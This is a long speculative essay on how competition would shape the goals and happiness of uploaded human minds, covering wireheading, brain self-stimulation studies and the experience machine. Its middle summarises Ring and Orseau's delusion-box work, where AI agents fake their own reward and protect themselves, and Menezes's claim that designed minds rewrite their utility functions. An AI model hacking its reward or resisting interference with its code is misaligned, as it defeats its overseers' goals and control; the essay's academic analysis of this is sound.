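Even if Nora and everyone like her refuse the edit and keep their love of art for as long as they run, their goals could still become rare. Suppose that out of 1,000 uploads, 900 refuse and 90 accept on condition that they and all their copies pay $60,000 a year to art. The other 10 have no attachment to art; they may always have loved accounting, or may have accepted the edit without conditions. Setting up a new copy costs $40,000, and everyone spends whatever money they have left on copies.

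| Upload | Income | Hardware and living costs | Paid to art | Left for copies | Number at the start | Number after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the edit | $50,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 | $0 | 900 | 900 |
| Accepts with a promise to art | $100,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 | 90 | 683 |
| Has no attachment to art | $100,000 | $20,000 | $0 | $80,000 | 10 | 2,430 |

After five years, uploads with no attachment to art have gone from 1 per cent of the population to about 61 per cent, although no art lover has lost a goal against her will. Art receives more money than before, because the uploads who accepted the edit and promised money to art have multiplied too. This would not last, because the accountants' wage would fall as their number grew. At $80,000, an upload who had promised $60,000 to art would have nothing left for copies. Below that, she would have to break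 her promise or run at a loss, while her unattached rivals could keep going until the wage fell to $20,000. If she had promised 60 per cent of her income instead of a fixed sum, she could cover her costs until the wage fell to $50,000. The promise makes the edit acceptable to an art lover, but it also removes most of the advantage the edit would give her lineage.

The result depends on the unattached uploads spending their spare income on copies. If they spent it on holidays instead, that income would not increase their numbers. Investors looking for pliable uploads would make such spending less likely, because they would finance the ones who promised to reinvest.

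Selection may also favour a way of valuing the future that Everitt and colleagues call hedonistic and regard as a flaw. An upload who thinks "I would be just as happy as an accountant" accepts a profitable edit without demanding compensation for giving up her old goals. But if she took the same reasoning further, she would choose an edit that made her happy with everything, and would then have little reason to work. The uploads most likely to spread would willingly take on whatever goals an employer paid for, but have no interest in goals that merely made them easy to please.

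Miller and colleagues describe how far artificial intelligences might change their own goals in an extremely competitive environment. They assume that many agents compete for the resources they need to survive, that falling slightly behind is fatal, that all have the same technology, and that they do not agree to limit the competition. An agent that gives 51 per cent of its utility function's weight to being a good ally is more attractive as an ally than one that gives 50 per cent, so each agent gains by giving up a little more of its original goal. The survivors end up with nearly the same utility function, which gives almost no weight to anything they first wanted. Uploads with savings, or with skills that rivals could not quickly copy, would not face such extreme conditions, so some of them could keep a goal that made them less competitive.

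Once a lineage had profitable goals, protecting them would help it grow, because copies that didn't drift back towards art would stay useful. Bostrom notes that a population that sometimes loses members to other values can keep its original values only if at least as many move the other way. In the example, few would move back, since an accountant who came to love art would have less to spend on copies. But a goal is profitable only while employers will pay for the work. If ordinary software took over accounting, an upload who loved accounting and so refused every edit would be in Nora's position, and one who could learn to love something else would replace her.

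## Euphoria by changing the reward system

An upload who lost her work to cheaper software could keep her goals and change only how she felt. The simplest method would imitate a brain implant. Whoever ran the emulation would add current to chosen simulated neurons, with no surgery or risk of infection. Another option is an edit that mimics a drug. The effects of either might fade, because brains adapt. When people take a drug repeatedly, it has less effect each time and often leaves them feeling worse when it wears off, and a faithful emulation would reproduce that too.

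Lasting euphoria would require a change to whatever pulls mood back to its usual level, the hedonic set point. The psychologists Oravecz, Tuerlinckx and Vandekerckhove model mood as a quantity that fluctuates at random and drifts back towards a home base. A simplified version is

tomorrow's mood = today's mood + *k* × (set point − today's mood) + effect of tomorrow's events

where *k*, between 0 and 1, is the speed of return. If the set point is 2, *k* is 0.5 and a promotion lifts an upload's mood to 10, her mood on the next three uneventful days will be 6, 4 and 3. An editor could raise the set point, weaken the effect of bad events, or lower *k* so that good moods lasted longer (bad moods would last longer too). The editor could also discard the formula and hold mood at its maximum whatever happened.

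### Wanting more without enjoying more

Dopamine systems drive "wanting", the pull that makes an animal or person go after a reward, according to a theory that Robinson and Berridge first published in 1993 and review in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024). The theory distinguishes wanting from "liking", the pleasure of having the reward. Scientists long regarded dopamine as the brain's pleasure chemical, which is why it looks like the obvious thing to adjust. In some people, drugs make the dopamine systems lastingly oversensitive, so that these people want the drug more and more without enjoying it any more than before.

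The evidence that wanting and pleasure are separate comes from experiments that change one without changing the other. Rats with raised dopamine run more eagerly towards sweet food, but according to *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* (2015), changes in dopamine do not reliably alter their signs of pleasure. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) describes studies in people, who can report both. Drugs that block dopamine receptors, or diets that reduce dopamine release, left their ratings of the pleasure of food, cocaine or heroin unchanged but reduced their reported desire for more.

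Wanting is also different from having a plan. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) describes it as a temporary peak of desire, often set off by a cue such as the sight or smell of a reward. It usually matches what a person has decided to pursue, but it can conflict with that decision, as when someone craves a drug she has resolved to give up. An upload who turned up her dopamine response might therefore become more driven without becoming happier. Raising liking would probably be harder. In a passage quoted in *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice*, Berridge and Robinson attribute wanting to large and robust neural systems and liking to smaller, fragile ones. An editor would have more trouble finding the smaller systems and could more easily damage them.

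### Rats, patients and the stimulator

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University, reported that rats would press a lever repeatedly when the only reward was a pulse of current to the brain. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* (2022) says that Olds had noticed a rat returning to the place where it had last been stimulated, and that the two men quickly built a device that let the animal stimulate itself. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains that the current went to the septal area, near the middle of the brain, and that rats learned to press for it about as fast as they learn to work for natural rewards. The experimenters alternated periods when the lever worked with periods when it did nothing. According to SimpleStudy's revision notes, *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, the septal rats spent more than 75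 per cent of the time at the lever when it worked and less than 22 per cent when it didn't.

*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports an experiment with 76 electrodes placed at roughly random points in the middle and front of rats' brains. Rats sought stimulation at 36 of the points, avoided it at 11 and showed no preference at the other 29. With the best placements, they pressed a lever for stimulation up to 7,000 times an hour, compared with five times or fewer when pressing had no effect. To measure how badly rats wanted the stimulation, the experimenters let them have three pulses at one lever, then made them cross an electrified grid to get three more at another. Well-fed rats endured stronger shocks to reach the lever than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours endured to reach food. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and began again at the same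 rate.

Olds's rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus stimulated themselves more or less until they collapsed, and *Dopamine and Beyond* (2022) confirms that rats will pursue some kinds of stimulation in preference to food and water. Popular accounts extend this to any animal that can stimulate its pleasure centre, but a rat with a septal electrode that pressed a lever 1,000 times when it had one hour a day pressed only 1,000 times in total when it had the lever all day. Interest could also fade quickly once the current stopped. In an account by Olds in HedWeb's *James Olds*, a rat whose lever had stopped working pressed it about seven times and went to sleep.

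Rats also don't always seek the strongest current they can get. *Stein & Ray (1959) Figure 1* shows the choices of two rats that had two levers each. Both levers delivered the same kind of pulse, but one raised the current slightly for the next press and the other lowered it. Over four and six hours, the rats switched levers often enough to keep the current within a fairly narrow range. None of these experiments measured pleasure. Crossing an electrified grid shows that a rat wants something, but not how much it enjoys what it gets.

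Human patients could say what they felt. The psychiatrist Robert Heath gave two patients buttons connected to electrodes in several parts of their brains, and concluded in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) that people will stimulate some regions frequently for reasons other than pleasure. José Delgado's *Physical Control of the Mind* (1969) describes a man with narcolepsy who spent 17 weeks carrying a stimulator with a built-in counter. The man most often stimulated a point in the septal region, which he said felt good, as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he never reached one and often became impatient.

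Heath's most famous subject was B-19, a 24-year-old man who had been hospitalised repeatedly for suicidal depression. According to Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), Heath's now notorious experiment tested whether pleasurable stimulation would lead B-19, who was gay, to have sex with a woman. B-19 reported pleasure and warmth, and pleaded for a few more presses whenever the experimenters took the stimulator away. His case is weak evidence about other people, because he was seriously ill and Heath was looking for a particular result.

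*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a case much closer to that of an upload who can adjust her own feelings. A 48-year-old woman had an electrode in her right thalamus to relieve chronic pain, and could adjust the current at home. She found that it also produced erotic sensations, which were strongest when she ran it continuously at 75 per cent of the maximum and added short bursts at full strength. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and hygiene, tampered with the device to get more current, and developed an ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial. She had attacks of anxiety and became almost completely inactive. She sometimes begged others to limit her access, but each time she soon demanded the stimulator back. Portenoy and colleagues concluded that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation.

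Her behaviour fits Robinson and Berridge's distinction better than it fits the idea of a woman overwhelmed by pleasure. It also shows that a person's considered wishes may not stop her from using a dial within reach. But she and the rats had to keep doing something to get the next pulse, and her dial gave her a reason to seek more. An upload who held her mood permanently at its maximum would have the constant bliss they lacked, and no reason to seek more.

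### Raising every feeling or making them all the same

The philosopher David Pearce proposes raising the set point for mood. Nobody would suffer, but the difference between feeling good and feeling even better would still guide behaviour, much as the difference between bad and good does now. Suppose an uploaded lawyer feels −5 when she loses a case, 0 when she settles it and 5 when she wins. Adding 10 to every score would preserve the differences that guide her behaviour, while setting every score to 15 would remove them.

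| Outcome | Feeling now | With 10 added | With constant bliss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses in court | −5 | 5 | 15 |
| Settles | 0 | 10 | 15 |
| Wins in court | 5 | 15 | 15 |

Suppose she has a 60 per cent chance of winning in court and decides by how she expects to feel. At present, going to court is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−5) = 1 on average, and settling is worth 0, so she goes to court. With 10 added to every score, court is worth 11 and settling 10, so she makes the same choice. Her other choices among these outcomes would also stay the same, because every average rises by 10. With constant bliss, court, settlement and staying in bed are all worth 15, so her feelings give her no reason to choose one over another.

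The rule holds only when the options last equally long. An upload whose days average −2 might prefer not to run at all if she counts not existing as 0. With 10 added, her days average 8, and she would rather keep running. The edit would leave her decisions in court unchanged but could change whether she agrees to be copied.

A brain probably has a limit to how good it can feel, so raising every reward by the same amount may change its choices. If the lawyer's limit is 12, adding 10 gives her 5 for a loss, 10 for a settlement and only 12 for a win. Going to court is now worth 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 5 = 9.2, less than the 10 she gets by settling, so she starts to settle cases that she should fight. An editor could avoid this by shrinking the differences to fit under the limit, but small differences might then be lost in the ordinary noise of neurons firing.

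Mood also affects judgement. A cheerful lawyer may overestimate her 60 per cent chance, an effect the calculation leaves out because adding 10 to a column of numbers changes no probabilities. The calculation also assumes that liking and wanting move together. An edit that raised only her liking might make her enjoy a victory more without making her more inclined to prepare for the next case. Pearce does have some support from the few people who are in good spirits most of the time and still hold jobs, avoid danger and mind when things go wrong. They show that a high set point can coexist with working motivation, though nobody knows how much higher it could go.

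### Small steps towards permanent bliss

Sotala's essay *Technology will destroy human nature* describes how someone who doesn't want constant bliss might still end up with it. An upload has a bad day and edits herself to feel slightly better all the time. Permanent bliss then seems less repellent, so she edits herself a little more. She can see others who are never unhappy, and the option is always open. Sotala warns in his 2012 paper that a mind that has changed itself enough may no longer want to fix itself.

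An upload like Nora, who judges edits by her present goals, would refuse any that she expected to make her do less for art. But she could overlook small losses. If each edit reduced the effort she put into art by 3 per cent, forty edits would leave her making about 30 per cent of her original effort. A safety pact would help only if she could not talk the overseer out of it. The woman with the thalamic electrode asked for limits on her access, but could still get the stimulator back by demanding it.

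Each edit might also make the next one less tempting, since the first was a response to a bad day and an upload with a higher set point would have fewer bad days. Whether she continued would depend largely on what the edit changed. She might be content to stop if it increased liking, but would make further edits sooner if it increased wanting, especially wanting more edits. The essay's argument is therefore strongest for an upload with an oversensitive reward system and constant access to the controls.

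Andrés Gómez Emilsson, who studies consciousness, has proposed a form of wireheading meant to avoid such traps. He distinguishes fast euphoria, the keenness that comes with stimulants or the expectation of something great, from slow euphoria, such as the calm of a massage, and from a spiritual kind that comes with a changed view of the world. In his design, feeling one kind temporarily weakens the response to that kind and makes another easier to feel. He imagines two users who work with zest in the morning, have strange and creative experiences in the afternoon and relax completely at night. They always feel wonderful but never want to stay in one state for long.

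The design directly addresses the compulsive repetition seen in 1986. It would be hard to build, because the editor would have to control the transitions between moods as well as their level. It might also not survive competition. Gómez Emilsson hopes that his users could earn a living by discovering new states of mind and selling instructions for reaching them, but this would work only while customers had money to spare. An employer who wanted only the morning's work could save a snapshot at nine o'clock, run copies from it, and stop them before the afternoon.

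### Whether minds free of selection would stop working

Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, makes a much broader claim. He argues that any sufficiently intelligent designed mind will discover how to rewrite its utility function, simplify it and become inert unless it is subject to evolutionary pressure. His example is a program that slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid until they are in order. After *n* moves its score is

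100 − *n* if the tiles are in order, and −*n* if they are not

In Menezes's example, the program needs two moves to solve the puzzle from the starting position, so its best possible score is 98. He then lets the program replace its scoring rule with one that gives an infinite score however the tiles are arranged. Solving the puzzle can't score higher than that, so the program replaces the rule and leaves the puzzle unsolved. He thinks designers could only delay this, since a mind far cleverer than theirs would find a way around any protection they built.

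The conclusion depends on whether the program scores the rewrite by its old reward rule or the new one. Menezes's program uses the new one, which makes it hedonistic in Everitt and colleagues' sense. What they call a realistic program would use the old rule. Under that rule, a rewrite that takes one step and leaves the tiles out of order is worth −1, while solving the puzzle is worth 98, so the program would leave its protections alone. Menezes therefore shows what a hedonistic mind would do, but not that every mind would become hedonistic.

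Menezes accepts that the argument fails if conscious beings do something that maximising a utility function can't explain. Uploads may be such a case, since they have no stored function to rewrite. The woman with the electrode is the closest human example, because she became nearly inactive. But she kept trying to increase the current, which a perfectly satisfied program would have no reason to do. Menezes is more persuasive about populations. People evolved hunger, loneliness and boredom because ancestors who lacked such feelings left fewer descendants. If a lineage no longer had to earn its hardware, nothing would remove members who chose bliss. Competition could remove such uploads later, but it couldn't stop any one of them from making the choice.

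The neuroscientist Randal Koene argues in *Embracing competitive developments* that a thinking being in a competitive world needs, above all, a consistent reward mechanism directed at survival. Without a fixed purpose rooted in its drives, it may fall into nihilism and then become passive, kill itself or lose out to rivals that still want resources. He suspects that human intelligence depends on a fine balance that most modifications would endanger. He still favours brain emulation, because access to every operation in a mind would let people try gradual changes, including to reward, and keep those that preserve survival-oriented behaviour.

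Koene's requirement is too strict for uploads. A copy who doesn't mind deletion can belong to a very successful lineage, and one who loves accounting can pay her rent without thinking about survival. Her lineage needs somebody who wants to do things that bring in hardware. His suspicion about the finely tuned balance is harder to judge. Ordinary people differ widely in cheerfulness and ambition without falling into catatonic passivity, which suggests some room for safe changes. But an edit could easily go beyond that natural range, and his caution seems right there.

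### Which kind of happiness would spread

Constant bliss is bad for fitness. An upload who wants nothing won't earn anything, so she needs another way to pay for her hardware. Like the upload who retires by slowing down, she could live on the interest from her savings, but her lineage would not grow. A working copy could support her instead. If hardware rents for $10,000 a year per upload, that copy would need at least $20,000 a year to pay for both of them, and a competitor without a dependant could work for half as much.

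A lineage might profit by promising its workers short periods of bliss. If hardware costs $1.14 an hour, an hour of euphoria after each shift would cost little more than that, far less than most people would want for a holiday. Reward would still be tied to work, but workers might come to think only about the end of the shift.

A raised set point needn't be a disadvantage if motivation still works and the good feelings don't use extra computing power. It could even be a large advantage. Beth, one of the three contract lawyers, stopped copying herself when the wage reached $35,000. If a higher set point led her to believe that a copy could live happily on the $5,000 that satisfied Cora, her lowest acceptable wage would fall to $20,000. Her lineage could then keep growing at wages that had previously stopped it. However, if she wanted the money for art or for her family, feeling better might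 not change the wage she would accept.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects uploads to be fairly happy, because happy workers tend to be more productive. Pearce also expects happiness to help with work. He argues that low mood makes people withdraw and give up, while high mood makes more things seem worth doing. Depressed patients do struggle to start activities that they used to find rewarding. *Dopamine and Beyond* contrasts them with a rat that becomes more energetic and eager just after receiving stimulation. But the rat puts its energy into getting more stimulation, and an employer would need an upload to put hers into the job.

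That tendency may partly run the other way, since people who do well at work have more to be happy about. It also comes from brains in which pleasure and drive usually rise together. If an editor could separate them, employers would pay for the drive. If pleasure had no effect on output, selection would neither favour it nor remove it, and uploads who worked eagerly without enjoying anything could spread as fast as happy ones. Some jobs may go better with a little unhappiness. A safety inspector who worries might find faults that a contented one would miss. A lineage that copies workers from snapshots might choose a programmer's best hour by looking only at her finished code. She might have enjoyed that hour, but it might also have been the anxious hour before a deadline, and the lineage would then start thousands of copies in that state.

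## Life in a simulated utopia

An upload can also try to become happier by changing her surroundings instead of her reward system. She could wake every morning in a house by a warm sea, with a good library and friends living along the beach.

What an upload gives up by living in a simulated utopia depends on who else is there and how much she knows. The essay *contact with reality* points out that connecting someone to a machine determines neither. An upload might live in a paradise she knows is simulated, enjoying it as people enjoy a game. She might have chosen to erase her memory of entering, so that she takes it for the real world. Or she might stay in the ordinary world with a single comforting delusion. Sotala gives the example of an upload who is distressed by her friends' deaths and makes herself believe that they are always alive.

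### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a device that lets an artificial agent rewrite its own observations. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and also a small program, *d*, for the box to run. The world responds with an observation, *o*<sub>world</sub>, and the agent receives

*o* = *d*(*o*<sub>world</sub>)

At first *d* passes everything through unchanged. Ring and Orseau ask which of four agents would change *d* if each had unlimited computing power and had explored enough to suspect that the box exists.

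A reinforcement-learning agent tries to maximise a reward signal between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of its observations. If it had a box that controlled what it observes, it would program the box to show a reward of 1 forever. If it expects an average reward of *r* without the box, it will start trying to use the box, at the latest, once it puts the chance that the box exists above 1/(2 − *r*). With an average reward of 0.5, that threshold is two-thirds.

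A goal-seeking agent wants observations that show it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves their value. Suppose real success takes ten steps and a box could fake the right observations in three. The fake is then worth 128 times as much, so the agent will try to use the box even if it thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that the box exists. A prediction-seeking agent wants to guess its next observation correctly, so it uses the box to replace its observations of the complicated world with a sequence it already knows.

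Only the knowledge-seeking agent mostly avoids using the box. It wants to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible, and it cannot learn much about the outside world from observations it has programmed the box to show.

The three agents that use the box lose different amounts of information. The reinforcement-learning agent can fake its reward and let all other information through, but the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite their observations, which blinds them. This matters in Ring and Orseau's second version, where the environment can alter or delete an agent's code. There, the reinforcement-learning agent has everything it wants except safety. Ring and Orseau argue, for a simplified case, that its best behaviour is identical to that of an agent that cares only about surviving. The blinded agents also need to watch for danger, but every real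 observation interrupts the delusion. They might first look for a safe state by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. Similarly, an upload in a known paradise could keep watching the outside world, while one in a forgotten paradise would have to make herself safe before entering.

Sotala's upload presumably originally wanted its friends to be alive, but none of the four agents wants that. Whether they are alive doesn't depend on what the upload observes, and a knowledge-seeking agent would be just as satisfied to learn that they were dead. Hibbard argues that an agent can avoid deluding itself if it calculates utility from its model of the world instead of directly from its observations. Such an upload would predict that its friends would still be dead after it created the delusion, so it would gain nothing by creating it. The agent needs an accurate model, as *Wireheading, the Delusion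 Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges, but an agent without one could also come to harm in simpler ways, such as shooting itself with a pistol it mistook for a hair dryer.

People want their friends to live, and they also want to stop grieving. The delusion that a dead friend is alive satisfies only the second wish, so whether an upload chooses it depends on which wish is stronger. An upload who cares mainly about the facts would also reject a simulated paradise if she had to forget it was simulated, but she could accept one she knew was simulated, because she would believe nothing false in it.

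### Who would enter the experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes in their brains. He expected most people to refuse, and concluded that they care about more than how life feels from the inside. In his 1989 version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, users enter for life and do not remember entering.

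*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports that 66 of 79 first-year students surveyed preferred reality to life in the experience machine. But about a third of those 66 gave reasons that Nozick had said to set aside, such as the worry that the machine might break down.

Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking students to imagine that their whole life so far had taken place in the machine, and that they could now leave. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54 per cent chose to leave when told nothing about their real life, 13 per cent when told they would wake in a maximum-security prison, and 50 per cent when told they would be a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people prefer whatever life they already have, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias. Each group had only 24 students,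 so his figures are rough.

Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in the machine and had most of his best experiences there. A small majority said Boris should choose the machine. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected that these people might value reality but value a much happier life more. When Rowland changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, 73 of 81 people chose reality.

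| Experiment | People asked | The choice | Share choosing the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers, 2013 | 79 | Whether to enter Nozick's machine | 16% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | 24 | Whether to stay in the machine, with real life unknown | 46% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | 24 | Whether to stay, with real life in prison | 87% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | 24 | Whether to stay, with real life as a rich artist | 50% |
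| Weijers, 2013 | About 80 | What Boris should do, if the machine makes him happier | 55% |
| Rowland, 2017 | 81 | What Boris should do, if he is equally happy either way | 10% |
| Weijers, 2018 | 140 | Whether to enter a machine for one person | 42% |
| Weijers, 2018 | 101 | The same, after family and friends have entered their own | 68% |

Rowland's result shows that reality matters, but not how much. When happiness is equal, people give up none by choosing reality, so even someone who only suspects that reality matters should choose it. He also offered no "it makes no difference" option, although only one of the 73 respondents said they would have ticked it.

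The last two rows come from *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018), which followed up the philosopher Basil Smith's criticism of De Brigard's study. Smith pointed out that people who leave the machine lose everyone they know as well as their familiar world, so some of what looked like status quo bias might be attachment to other people. In Weijers's survey, acceptance rose by 26 points when family and friends had already entered machines of their own, even though respondents would meet only imitations of them. People interested in virtual reality and people who had recently felt depressed were also more likely to enter, but Weijers tested many traits without correcting for chance findings.

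An upload already lives in a computed world. If she entered a simulated utopia, she would leave a shared world, where other people respond to her and her actions have consequences, for one arranged to please her. If familiarity explains much of the resistance to such a move, uploads who work in virtual offices should find it easier than people do, and once inside they should seldom want to leave. Weijers's last result suggests that uploads might leave the shared world in groups, since each departure would give the friends who remain one less reason to stay.

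These experiments tested attitudes to simulated paradises in which people would forget they were in a simulation, and the participants had never been offered one. There is some behavioural evidence about paradises that people know are simulated. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, points to Second Life, an online virtual world whose users find meaning and fulfilment in experiences they know to be simulated. But these users can log off, and most of the people they meet there are real.

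### Peer's table legs

An upload with an unedited brain would get used to a house by the sea, and her mood would drift back to its set point. Her operator could restart her every Sunday from a snapshot taken on the day she arrived. Each week would then feel like the first, but she could never finish a long book or know a new friend for more than a week.

Greg Egan's 1994 novel *Permutation City* describes a different solution. Peer, an upload who often lives alone in worlds of his own making, has an "exoself", a program outside his mind that replaces his all-consuming passion with a new one at random intervals. At one point he is a woodworker who has made more than 160,000 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Before that, he immersed himself in higher mathematics, wrote hundreds of comic operas and spent 67 years studying the brain.

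Peer hardly needs a paradise, because he has edited his desires so that he is happy in an ordinary workshop. Editing desires requires far more understanding of the brain than changing the surroundings does. His hobbies also raise the question of whether a life can be poor even if the person living it is never bored.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom considers what people would do in a "solved world", where machines do all useful work better than they can. He distinguishes feeling bored, which an edit could prevent, from having a life that is actually uninteresting. Leisure might also lose much of its point, because few people would exercise for their health if a treatment worked as well, or study if they could have the knowledge installed. Hibbard hopes that people will find meaning in scientific discovery, but in Bostrom's solved world machines would make the discoveries sooner.

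Bostrom thinks people could still have purposes. They could set themselves goals that rule out shortcuts, as golfers do when they agree not to carry the ball to the hole. They could also do things that others want from them in particular. If a friend wants you to sing at her wedding, a better singer is no substitute. An upload who shares a known paradise with real friends could therefore have purposes without editing her mind. Alone with puppets, she would have to rely on games, and might eventually want an exoself like Peer's.

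If she forgot that her paradise was simulated, she could believe that her work mattered. She might spend years curing a disease that exists only in her simulation, with a sincere sense of purpose and as much determination as any real doctor, but she would cure no real patients. The machine Nozick described in 1989 can even add random events, so that success is uncertain.

### Rent, repairs and guards

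Uploads would have to consider who services their machines, a problem Nozick told his readers to ignore when they imagined everybody plugging in. Suppose an upload pays $10,000 a year for the hardware that runs her at human speed, and $2,000 for the computing that simulates her house, beach and weather. A guardian charges another $200 to pay her bills, replace failed machines, keep a backup elsewhere and deal with thieves. (These figures are invented.) Running her more slowly would reduce the first two costs in proportion, but not the guardian's fee, because the guardian's work would take just as long.

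| Speed relative to a human | Cost per calendar year | Time she experiences in that year | Cost of one subjective year | Savings that cover the cost at 5 per cent interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,200 | 365 days | $12,200 | $244,000 |
| 1/100 | $320 | 3.7 days | $32,000 | $6,400 |
| 1/1,000 | $212 | 8.8 hours | $212,000 | $4,240 |

Each year she experiences costs more when she runs more slowly. Slowing from a hundredth to a thousandth of human speed would save her only $108 per calendar year, and she would experience only a tenth as much time. She would not notice the slowdown in a private world, because everything in it would slow down with her. Friends who visited would have to run at her speed.

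Companions could cost more than the scenery. Puppets that only seem to be people might be cheap, but a conscious friend would need about as much hardware as the upload herself. For an upload running at human speed, paying for ten such friends would raise her yearly bill from $12,200 to $112,200. In a shared paradise, each resident could pay their own computing costs.

Slow uploads would also be easy to rob. To an upload running at a thousandth of human speed, a full day's warning would feel like 86 seconds, so her guardian would have to respond for her. Hanson expects uploads to be so afraid of pirates that some will prefer physical bodies, with skulls that destroy the brain inside if anyone breaks in. An upload in a rented paradise has given up that protection. If she knows she is in a simulation, she can at least check the accounts and dismiss a dishonest guardian. If she has forgotten,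 she doesn't know she has a guardian, so she has to choose one before she enters and can never replace it. Egan's character Peer pays for none of this because he is a stowaway, hidden in the software of a city built for richer uploads, but he is safe only while nobody finds him.

### What each utopia does to a lineage

Hanson points out that virtual worlds for leisure can be anything uploads want, but those for work have to reflect the physical, social or other realities the work involves. An accountant could work on a virtual beach as long as her figures were accurate. An upload who repaired real pipes through a robot could change the colour of the walls she saw, but she would need to see every leak in its real location.

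An upload can therefore combine a known paradise with a job by visiting it after work. If the scenery costs $2,000 for a full year, four hours every evening would cost about $330 a year. If Beth, the contract lawyer, wanted her $20,000 mainly for a house and travel, virtual versions might also lower the wage at which she allows copies. Selection would still remove evenings that were only frills in Hanson's sense.

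Living full time in a simulated utopia would harm an upload's fitness much as constant bliss would. Unlike an upload in constant bliss, she could still return to work if she needed money, though her skills might be out of date. Hanson warns people who do not want to be copied many times that they should get used to leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage", and a utopia resident with large savings would probably leave one too.

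An upload who had forgotten that her paradise was simulated would usually compete less well than one who remembered, because she would not know that she could look for work, respond to a rise in rent or make copies of herself. The exception would be a paradise that was secretly a workplace. A shipping company might give an upload who loves puzzles a toy harbour to manage, in which every toy ship stood for a real one. If her solutions worked in the real harbour, the company would have a contented worker who never asked for wages, and a reason to run thousands of copies of her. Such worlds would be difficult to design, since the puzzles would have to include everything that mattered about the real problem.

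How a single delusion affects an upload's work depends on whether the false belief is relevant to that work. A lawyer who thinks a dead friend is alive can draft most contracts well, and may do it better than one who is grieving. But the friend won't answer her messages. Somebody would have to either simulate him, which might require running another upload, or edit the lawyer to overlook the evidence that he is dead. That edit could also make her overlook mistakes in contracts.

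A lineage of uploaded minds could avoid grief by starting copies from a snapshot taken before a friend died and not telling them about the death. A copy that works for an hour and then stops would have little chance to find out, so selection would favour the old snapshot for such short tasks if grief made later snapshots less productive. A copy that had to deal with clients for years would eventually try to call her friend and find out.

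## Which of the changes selection would favour

Lineages of uploaded minds could run their copies faster, teach them to love accounting, hide a friend's death from them or let them retire. Lineages that made different changes would compete for hardware, so selection would favour the changes that leave a lineage with the most hardware in the long run.

Hendrycks (2023) points out in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that selection depends on inheritance but doesn't require genes or even reproduction, since imitating a successful design has the same effect. An edit could therefore spread among uploads because those with the edit made more copies of themselves or because rival lineages adopted it.

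### The changes compared

In the table, output and cost determine how much a lineage has left to reinvest. Willingness to copy affects how much of that it spends on growth, and stability of goals affects whether later copies keep the trait. Entries marked E rest on observations of people, animals or existing computers, those marked M follow from a model or a worked example, and those marked C are conjectures.

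| Change | Output | Cost | Willingness to copy | Stability of goals | Direction of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster hardware | Rises, then levels off (E, M) | Rises at least in proportion to speed (M) | No direct effect (C) | More time to drift in each calendar year (M) | Towards the most profitable speed |
| Fresh copies from a snapshot for each short task | Up severalfold (M) | Time to brief each copy (M) | Needs people who accept deletion (C) | High, because every copy starts with the same goals (M) | Strongly in favour |
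| Removing boredom and fatigue | Up over hours (E), unknown over years (C) | Experiments, cheap per copy in a large lineage (M) | Little effect (C) | Some risk of drift with each edit (M) | In favour for routine work |
| Hiring mental modules | Up for arithmetic (E), unknown for decisions (C) | Lower where the work is easy to explain (M) | Unknown | Weaker if the upload hires out her decisions (C) | In favour for separable tasks |
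| A goal that employers pay for | Up (M) | Less spending on other goals (M) | Up if spare income goes to copies (M) | High while the work pays (M) | In favour until demand falls |
| Constant bliss | Falls to nothing (M); a patient and some rats neglected themselves (E) | Hardware with no income (M) | None (C) | Old goals stop guiding action (M) | Against |
| Raised set point | Unknown (C), though cheerful people do hold jobs (E) | Almost nothing (C) | May rise (M) | Little change if good still feels better than bad (M) | In favour if motivation survives |
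| Simulated paradise after work | Little change (C) | Low (M) | May rise (C) | Little change (C) | Neutral or weakly in favour |
| Full-time simulated paradise | None (M) | Falls as the upload slows down, but never to zero (M) | Low (C) | Kept if she knows where she is, hard to act on if she has forgotten (C) | Against |
| One comforting delusion | Up on some short tasks, down where the false belief matters (C) | Keeping up the pretence (C) | Little effect (C) | Weaker (C) | In favour for short tasks only |

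None of the evidence comes from uploads. The conclusions that selection would not favour constant bliss or full-time paradise are the safest, since they assume little more than that somebody has to pay for hardware. The conclusion about the raised set point is among the least certain, because nobody knows how a much happier mind would work.

Selection might also favour minds that are less tempted by bliss. Tomasik (2014) argues that if a drug is common enough in an animal's surroundings, evolution will favour animals that don't find it very rewarding. Uploads would be in a similar position if they could all adjust their own pleasure. After many rounds of copying, most of those still working would descend from people who had never much wanted to increase their own pleasure.

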